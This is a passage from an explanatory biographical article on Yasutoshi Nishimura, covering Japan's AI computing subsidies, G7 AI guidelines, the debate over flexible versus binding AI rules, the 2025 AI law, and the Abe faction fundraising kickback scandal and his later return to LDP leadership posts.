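METI said that Sakura Internet, an Osaka cloud company, planned a system with 2.5 times the capacity of ABCI, the AI supercomputer of METI's research institute. The state would pay about half the cost, according to W.Media's *Japan to Pay Half of New Supercomputer to Boost Generative AI* (2023). Sakura's president, Kunihiro Tanaka, was a member of the AI Strategy Council, but METI awarded the money, under the Economic Security Promotion Act. According to METI, Nishimura defended the subsidy for SoftBank, a much richer company, three weeks later by saying that outside businesses and researchers would be able to use its machine too.

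ABCI was the quickest option because it already existed. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, won a first round of access for training language models, and Nishimura announced a second round on 29 August, METI reported. In November the ministry's research agency offered to subsidise developers' computing, with a fixed amount for small companies and half the cost for large ones. It chose Google Cloud as the provider, according to METI's *Call for Applicants Starts for Supporting the Development of Generative AI* (2023). Renting from an American company did not expand the domestic infrastructure that Nishimura had called a matter of economic security in July, but it let Japanese engineers start training models within months.

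The three cash subsidies totalled about ¥16.3 billion, roughly a twentieth of what Nishimura announced for the chipmaker Rapidus. METI approved larger sums after he left, including up to ¥72.5 billion in April 2024 for five AI computing projects, of which up to ¥50.1 billion was for Sakura Internet. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Saito (Excerpt)* (2024) records a further plan by SoftBank the next month. The programme for developers became GENIAC, which has paid for computing in repeated rounds. The latest round, in June 2026, supported 16 projects, according to METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026).

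By METI's count, more than 300 people gained experience of building models in GENIAC's first round. This is real progress towards the skills Nishimura wanted, but Japan is still far from catching up. In *AIの現状と課題*, Watanabe (2025) judged that Japan was struggling to compete on scale and had better prospects in smaller models and specialised uses. The trade argument also still applies. Japan's digital deficit was ¥6.7 trillion in 2024, and in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, 鶴岡 (2025), speaking for METI, warned that complete dependence on foreign AI could widen it.

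### The end of the Hiroshima AI Process's first year

On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders published voluntary guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The digital ministers met online on 1 December to complete the year's work. Junji Suzuki, Matsumoto's successor, chaired the discussion of the Hiroshima AI Process and Kono chaired the one on data, so Nishimura took part without leading either.

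His statement in METI's *G7 Digital & Tech Ministers’ Meeting Held* (2023) took the same position as in April. He wanted to balance innovation and discipline, and said that METI and Suzuki's ministry were writing AI guidelines for businesses to help do so. He said Japan would work with the United States and others on interoperable rules so that companies could operate across borders, and that its public and private sectors would work to build up AI development. Two weeks later he resigned as minister. The two ministries published the non-binding guidelines in April 2024.

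### Binding rules or flexible ones

There was a good argument for Nishimura's preference for flexibility. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them while considering the bill. Japan might have fared worse. A member of the AI Strategy Council observed that Japanese statutes tend to define their requirements in so much detail that they fail to keep up, leaving some things unregulated that should be regulated and regulating others that should not be.

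But the same member rejected the choice between regulating and not regulating. A sensible binding rule on serious threats to human rights, security or democracy could help businesses by letting them predict what the law would require. It could also state principles and let companies work out how to meet them. Nishimura's contrast between flexible rules and "uniform" prior controls left out this option. It also described the EU's approach unfairly, since the AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk uses. For those uses, it requires automatic event logs and human oversight (成迫, 2026, *AIは「なぜそうしたのか」を説明できるか*).

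Nishimura had also seen the weakness of voluntary rules as COVID-19 minister, when he relied on requests for bars to close. The bars that stood to lose most by closing had the strongest reason to ignore the requests. An AI developer has a similar reason to skip an expensive safety test if it is voluntary. The comparison is imperfect because large companies have more reputation to lose than a bar does, and Japan's privacy and copyright laws bind them anyway.

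Some feared that binding rules would hold back the industry. The Institute of Geoeconomics (2025) found that Europe had the most comprehensive AI law and was far behind the United States and China in developing generative models. However, Europe was already behind when the AI Act came into force in August 2024, and Japan fell behind without such a law. Watanabe attributed Japan's lag to causes such as too little investment, too few specialists and a shortage of training data. Nishimura's subsidies were meant to address some of these problems.

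Flexible rules also depend on being able to correct mistakes after they happen. That is plausible for the risks Nishimura named in April, since a court can award damages for a copied work and a ministry can tighten its rules after a leak, but much less plausible for irreversible harm. He did not address catastrophic risk or the loss of human control over AI in his statements from April to December 2023. The G7 touched on the subject in its code of conduct, which asked developers to consider, among other dangers, models that copy themselves or train other models.

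### Japan's 2025 AI law

In May 2025 the Diet passed Japan's first general law on AI, the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies. It took full effect that September. The act set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and made up of all the cabinet ministers. It also requires the government to draw up a national AI plan and promote shared computing facilities. Companies must cooperate with government policy, but the act has no penalties for those that don't. When AI infringes people's rights, the government can investigate and then give guidance or advice.

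The bill is close to what Nishimura had advocated, with state help for developers and no uniform controls in advance. It goes further than his guidelines in one respect, by giving the government a statutory basis for looking into particular cases. But he had been out of office for more than a year when the cabinet submitted it, and Kishida, the LDP's project team and several of the council's experts had also argued for some version of this approach in 2023.

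The government has applied the law in the same spirit. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's AI policy office was telling audiences that Japan should actively apply AI to social problems and adjust quickly as the technology advanced. According to 成迫, METI published a guide in April 2026 to civil liability when people use AI, with self-driving robots among its examples. People who are harmed can still sue under ordinary law.

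In January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked the social network X to improve its safeguards after users of its chatbot, Grok, had made sexualised images of real people without their consent. This was an early test of the advisory approach, as the office could not fine X under the AI law if it refused. Several other governments, some with powers to fine or block X, were pressing the company at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much effect the Japanese request had on its own.

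## The fundraising scandal, resignation and return to the party leadership

Nishimura resigned as industry minister on 14 December 2023, a few weeks after prosecutors began questioning legislators about money that LDP factions had left out of their accounts. The Abe faction had left out far more than any other.

### How the kickbacks worked

The factions raised money by selling tickets to fundraising parties. The Abe faction gave most of its legislators a sales quota based on how many elections they had won and what posts they had held, according to Jiji Press' *安倍派幹部7人、不起訴へ 共謀の立証困難と判断* (2024). Legislators who sold more than their quota got the extra money.

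Faction members received the money they raised above their quotas in one of two ways, according to the Tokyo District Court's judgment on the faction's treasurer. Some paid all their takings to the faction, which then returned the surplus, often by hand. The faction let others keep some or all of the surplus instead of paying it in. Members without a quota could have everything they raised.

A faction may legally give money to its members if it reports doing so. Under the Political Funds Control Act, political groups must file a yearly report of their income and spending, so that the public can see where politicians' money comes from. The Abe faction reported the surplus neither as income from tickets nor as a donation to the legislator. Legislators who received the money generally left it out of their own groups' reports too.

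In a hypothetical example, a legislator has a quota of 50 tickets at ¥20,000 each and sells 80. The legislator pays the faction ¥1.6 million and gets ¥600,000 back.

| Invented example | What happened | What the reports showed |
|---|---|---|
| Faction's income from tickets | ¥1,600,000 | ¥1,000,000 |
| Faction's donation to the legislator's group | ¥600,000 | Nothing |
| Amount left with the faction | ¥1,000,000 | ¥1,000,000 |
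| Legislator's group's income from the faction | ¥600,000 | Nothing |

The faction's two omissions cancelled out, so its books appeared to balance. The legislator had ¥600,000 that nobody outside could trace.

The most reliable total for the faction comes from the treasurer's trial, where the court found that the faction had left out about ¥675 million of income and ¥676 million of spending between 2018 and 2022, nearly 40 per cent of the true amounts. The LDP's own inquiry had found about ¥580 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan’s ruling LDP punishes 39 members over political funds scandal*, but that figure was for money that 85 current and prospective legislators had failed to declare, and some of them belonged to another faction.

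The LDP's list, published in February 2024, attributed ¥1 million to Nishimura over the five years, a small sum by the faction's standards. Prosecutors were pursuing three legislators who had each allegedly received more than ¥40 million. Nishimura faced harder questions about his role as one of the faction's leaders.

### Resignation and the prosecutors' decision

At his last press conference as minister, Nishimura said he had submitted his resignation to the chief cabinet secretary, Hirokazu Matsuno. He said he had decided to take responsibility because many people had suspicions about political funds and an investigation was under way. He did not want the affair to delay the government's work, and had waited for the Diet session to end. He also apologised for creating distrust in politics, according to METI's transcript. He did not say whether he had received any money, but said he was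 having his accounts and bank books checked again. He said he would cooperate with investigators and explain himself as soon as he could.

Three other ministers from the Abe faction left the same day: Matsuno, Junji Suzuki (internal affairs) and Ichiro Miyashita (agriculture). Suzuki's ministry received the factions' financial reports. The press had been reporting for several days that Kishida planned to replace Nishimura, so Nishimura probably had little choice but to resign. Ken Saito took over METI and its unfinished work on Rapidus and the AI guidelines for businesses.

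On 19 January 2024 prosecutors charged the faction's treasurer, Junichiro Matsumoto, without arresting him. They did not charge Nishimura or the six other senior members named in a criminal complaint. The law makes a group's treasurer responsible for its reports, so prosecutors could charge the politicians over the faction's reports only if they could show a conspiracy with Matsumoto. All seven denied any part in the omissions. Jiji Press reported that investigators found no other evidence of a conspiracy and apparently concluded that they could not prove one.

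Many voters were unconvinced. After reports that faction leaders had described the payments as a matter for the chairman, an 82-year-old man in Tokyo called it a farce to blame a dead man. A company employee in Yokohama told Jiji Press that the faction had merely sacrificed a staff member.

On 30 September 2024, Matsumoto received a three-year prison sentence, suspended for five years. He argued that in the first two years he had not known that some legislators were holding money back. The court replied that he had known the faction was making payments and leaving them off its reports. It was enough that he knew the reports were false, even if he did not know every amount. To convict Nishimura of conspiracy, prosecutors would have had to prove that he also knew the reports were false and had agreed with Matsumoto to file them.

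A professor who had filed a complaint about the 2020–2022 reports asked for a review of the decision not to charge Nishimura and seven other former senior members, now including former prime minister Yoshiro Mori. In Japan, panels of citizens chosen by lot carry out such reviews. On 13 March 2026 a Tokyo panel ruled that the prosecutors' decision was reasonable, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel Backs Decision Not to Indict 8 Ex-Abe Faction Members*.

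Nishimura has never faced trial over the fundraising scandal, and no court has ruled on what he knew. Across all the factions, prosecutors charged twelve people, four of them former legislators. Yasutada Ono, a former upper house member, was the first of the four to receive a verdict after a trial. In June 2026 the Tokyo District Court fined him ¥600,000 but acquitted him of part of the charge, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Lawmaker Ono Found Partly Not Guilty over Slush Funds Scandal*.

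### Who restarted the payments?

Nishimura became the faction's secretary-general and ran its day-to-day business after he left Suga's cabinet in October 2021. He held the post for ten months, until August 2022 (The Japan Times, 2024). The faction nearly ended the kickbacks during that time.

In April 2022 Abe, then the faction's chairman, said the practice should stop. A gunman killed him on 8 July. On 5 August Nishimura met three other senior members, Ryu Shionoya, Hakubun Shimomura and Hiroshige Seko, to discuss what to do. Five days later he joined Kishida's cabinet and gave up the secretary-general's post. The kickbacks continued that year, and the faction again left them out of its report for 2022.

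Nishimura gave his account on 1 March 2024 to the lower house's political ethics panel, which questions members without putting them under oath. He said that only the chairman and the head of the faction's office handled the kickbacks. He said that Abe had wanted to end them because such opaque money could arouse suspicion, and that the leaders had not discussed whether the payments were legal or whether to report them. "I did not recognize the illegality of the money," he said, according to *Still Mysterious Kickback System* (2024), a blogger's account of the hearings. He said that the August meeting had reached no conclusion.

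Three of the four people who had discussed the matter, including Nishimura, gave different accounts of the outcome within weeks of each other. Shionoya told the panel that the faction had decided to continue the payments for 2022, though by an ambiguous process. Seko told the upper house's panel that the meeting was meant to "listen to everyone's opinions". He said the participants had decided to give members who beat their quotas something other than cash, and that it was unclear why the cash payments had continued, according to Asia News Network's *Japan’s LDP Abe faction exec says providing financial assistance to members necessary*.

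Matsumoto contradicted Nishimura more directly. In February 2025, after his conviction, Matsumoto told members of the lower house budget committee at a closed hearing that all the executives at the August meeting had agreed to resume the payments, according to Japan Press Weekly (2025). The outlet is close to the Communist Party, which had a legislator at the hearing.

That September, Matsumoto testified at Ono's trial that Shimomura had asked for the restart. He said Shimomura wanted the faction to pay one legislator, Yoshitaka Ikeda, and had told him that Abe had approved. Shimomura had told the budget committee in May that he had only passed on a member's request, and denied asking for the practice to resume, according to Jiji Press' *LDP’s Shimomura Asked for Kickback Restart* (2025).

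Matsumoto had an interest in spreading the blame, and the executives had an interest in denying it. But Matsumoto had already been sentenced when he made both statements, so he had less to gain than at his own trial. If he is right about the August meeting, Nishimura agreed to the restart, though nothing in the reported testimony suggests that Nishimura proposed it.

The court did not decide what each executive had said or agreed to. It noted Matsumoto's testimony that executives had discussed whether to continue the payments, and said that he had missed an opportunity to stop the false reporting. It also found that Matsumoto had to follow the decisions of the chairman and the executives on what happened to the surplus. This finding makes Nishimura's account harder to accept for the months after Abe's death. If only the chairman and the office handled kickbacks, there was then no chairman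 to approve them, and the treasurer lacked the authority to do so himself. Either one or more of the executives approved the restart, or they left the question open and the office carried on as before. Shionoya's "ambiguous process" would fit either possibility.

### Suspension and the 2024 election

Kishida personally questioned Nishimura at a Tokyo hotel on 27 March 2024. Jiji Press reported that Kishida was giving weight to the executives' failure to stop the payments and was considering punishments centred on refusing to back them in elections.

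On 4 April, the party disciplined 39 members. It suspended the party membership of Nishimura and Shimomura for a year, the third most severe of its eight penalties, and advised Shionoya and Seko to leave the party. The LDP's secretary-general, Toshimitsu Motegi, said the Abe faction's executives had received harsher penalties because of their roles, and called their political responsibility "extremely heavy".

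The LDP based penalties for members who had not led a faction on the amount involved, with the lowest band starting at ¥5 million. Nishimura's ¥1 million would not have brought even a formal warning. The party punished him as a leader of the faction, which fits poorly with his claim that the payments had nothing to do with its leaders. Shionoya complained that it was unfair for Kishida to escape punishment, and opposition legislators said the party's inquiry had failed to establish the facts, the South China Morning Post reported.

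Because of his suspension, Nishimura did not have the party's backing in the general election of 27 October 2024, which Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba, called soon after taking office. He stood as an independent, as he had in 2000 and 2003, and kept his seat. Shimomura lost his seat, as did Tsuyoshi Takagi, who had succeeded Nishimura as the faction's secretary-general. The LDP and its coalition partner, Komeito, lost their majority in the lower house. In November the LDP, now short of votes, let Nishimura into its parliamentary group while he was still suspended from the party. He regained his full rights as a member when the suspension ended in April 2025.

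### Return under Takaichi

Sanae Takaichi won the LDP leadership on 4 October 2025 and became prime minister later that month. Nishimura had sponsored her first leadership bid in 2021, which Abe also supported. At the end of October she returned him to the post of acting chair of the party's election strategy committee, which ranks just below the chair.

Takaichi called a general election for 8 February 2026, and the LDP won by a landslide. Nishimura stood as an official LDP candidate for the first time since 2021 and held Hyogo 9th. Later that month he succeeded Keiji Furuya as chairman of the committee, and Takaichi reappointed him on 16 September.

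The election chief is one of the LDP's four senior executives, along with the secretary-general, the policy chief and the chair of the General Council, which approves party decisions. The committee plans campaigns, assesses possible candidates, negotiates with the party's local branches and recommends whom the LDP should support. The LDP can adopt someone as its official candidate or merely recommend a candidate who stands without the party label, as often happens in local elections. The party had refused to adopt Nishimura as an official candidate less than two years before his reappointment. After he was reappointed, he said he would work for the victory of every official and recommended candidate in the local elections due in spring 2027, 神戸新聞 reported.

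Nishimura's old friendship with Takaichi may have helped, but she also brought back others from the Abe faction's leadership. Koichi Hagiuda became executive acting secretary-general in October 2025, and Matsuno became head of the party's organisation and campaign headquarters when Nishimura became election chief. All three had been among the seven executives whom prosecutors declined to charge in January 2024. Their return suggests a decision to treat the scandal as closed, at least for party posts.

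Komeito left the coalition on 10 October 2025, after 26 years of alliance with the LDP, saying that Takaichi's party had not responded adequately to the political funding scandal. Nishimura became acting election chief three weeks later. The Communist legislator Takaaki Tamura, who attended Matsumoto's closed hearing, had already called on the Diet to summon the faction's former executives because their statements about the kickbacks might have been false, according to Japan Press Weekly.

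When Takaichi kept Nishimura and Hagiuda in September 2026, press coverage again mentioned their part in the scandal. She said she had chosen her executives so that the government and the party could "go all out". Her secretary-general, Shunichi Suzuki, said that "promoting harmony" within the LDP was essential to political stability, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi largely retains key ruling party execs in 1st revamp* (2026). Both arguments would apply to keeping almost any sitting executive.

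Nishimura in particular has a better case. The sum attributed to him was small, he served his full suspension, and his constituents have re-elected him twice since the scandal broke, the first time without the party's help. But the voters of Hyogo 9th were choosing a representative, and they had no more evidence than anyone else about what happened at the August 2022 meeting. Nishimura's account of it still conflicts with Shionoya's and Matsumoto's.
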